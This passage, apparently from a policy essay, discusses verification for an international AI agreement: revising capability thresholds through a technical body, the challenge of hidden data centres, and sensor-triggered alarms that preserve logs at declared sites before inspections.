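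Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the thresholds would also need frequent revision. A government could then block an update to the thresholds instead of blocking an accusation. To prevent this, the agreement could let a technical body change the thresholds within limits set in advance.

Secret data centres would be the hardest test for verification. Their operators would not volunteer monitoring data, and the host government might control the power-grid records that could expose the sites. If there were signs of a secret site, Washington or Beijing could still refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea refused the IAEA.

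Automatic triggers are therefore more promising at declared sites, where operators have already accepted sensors. An alarm there could first preserve the site's logs. The operator would then have a day to explain the alarm, and inspectors would visit only if the explanation did not match the records. This would limit visits and the secrets they exposed, while making it harder for an operator to erase evidence before inspectors arrived.
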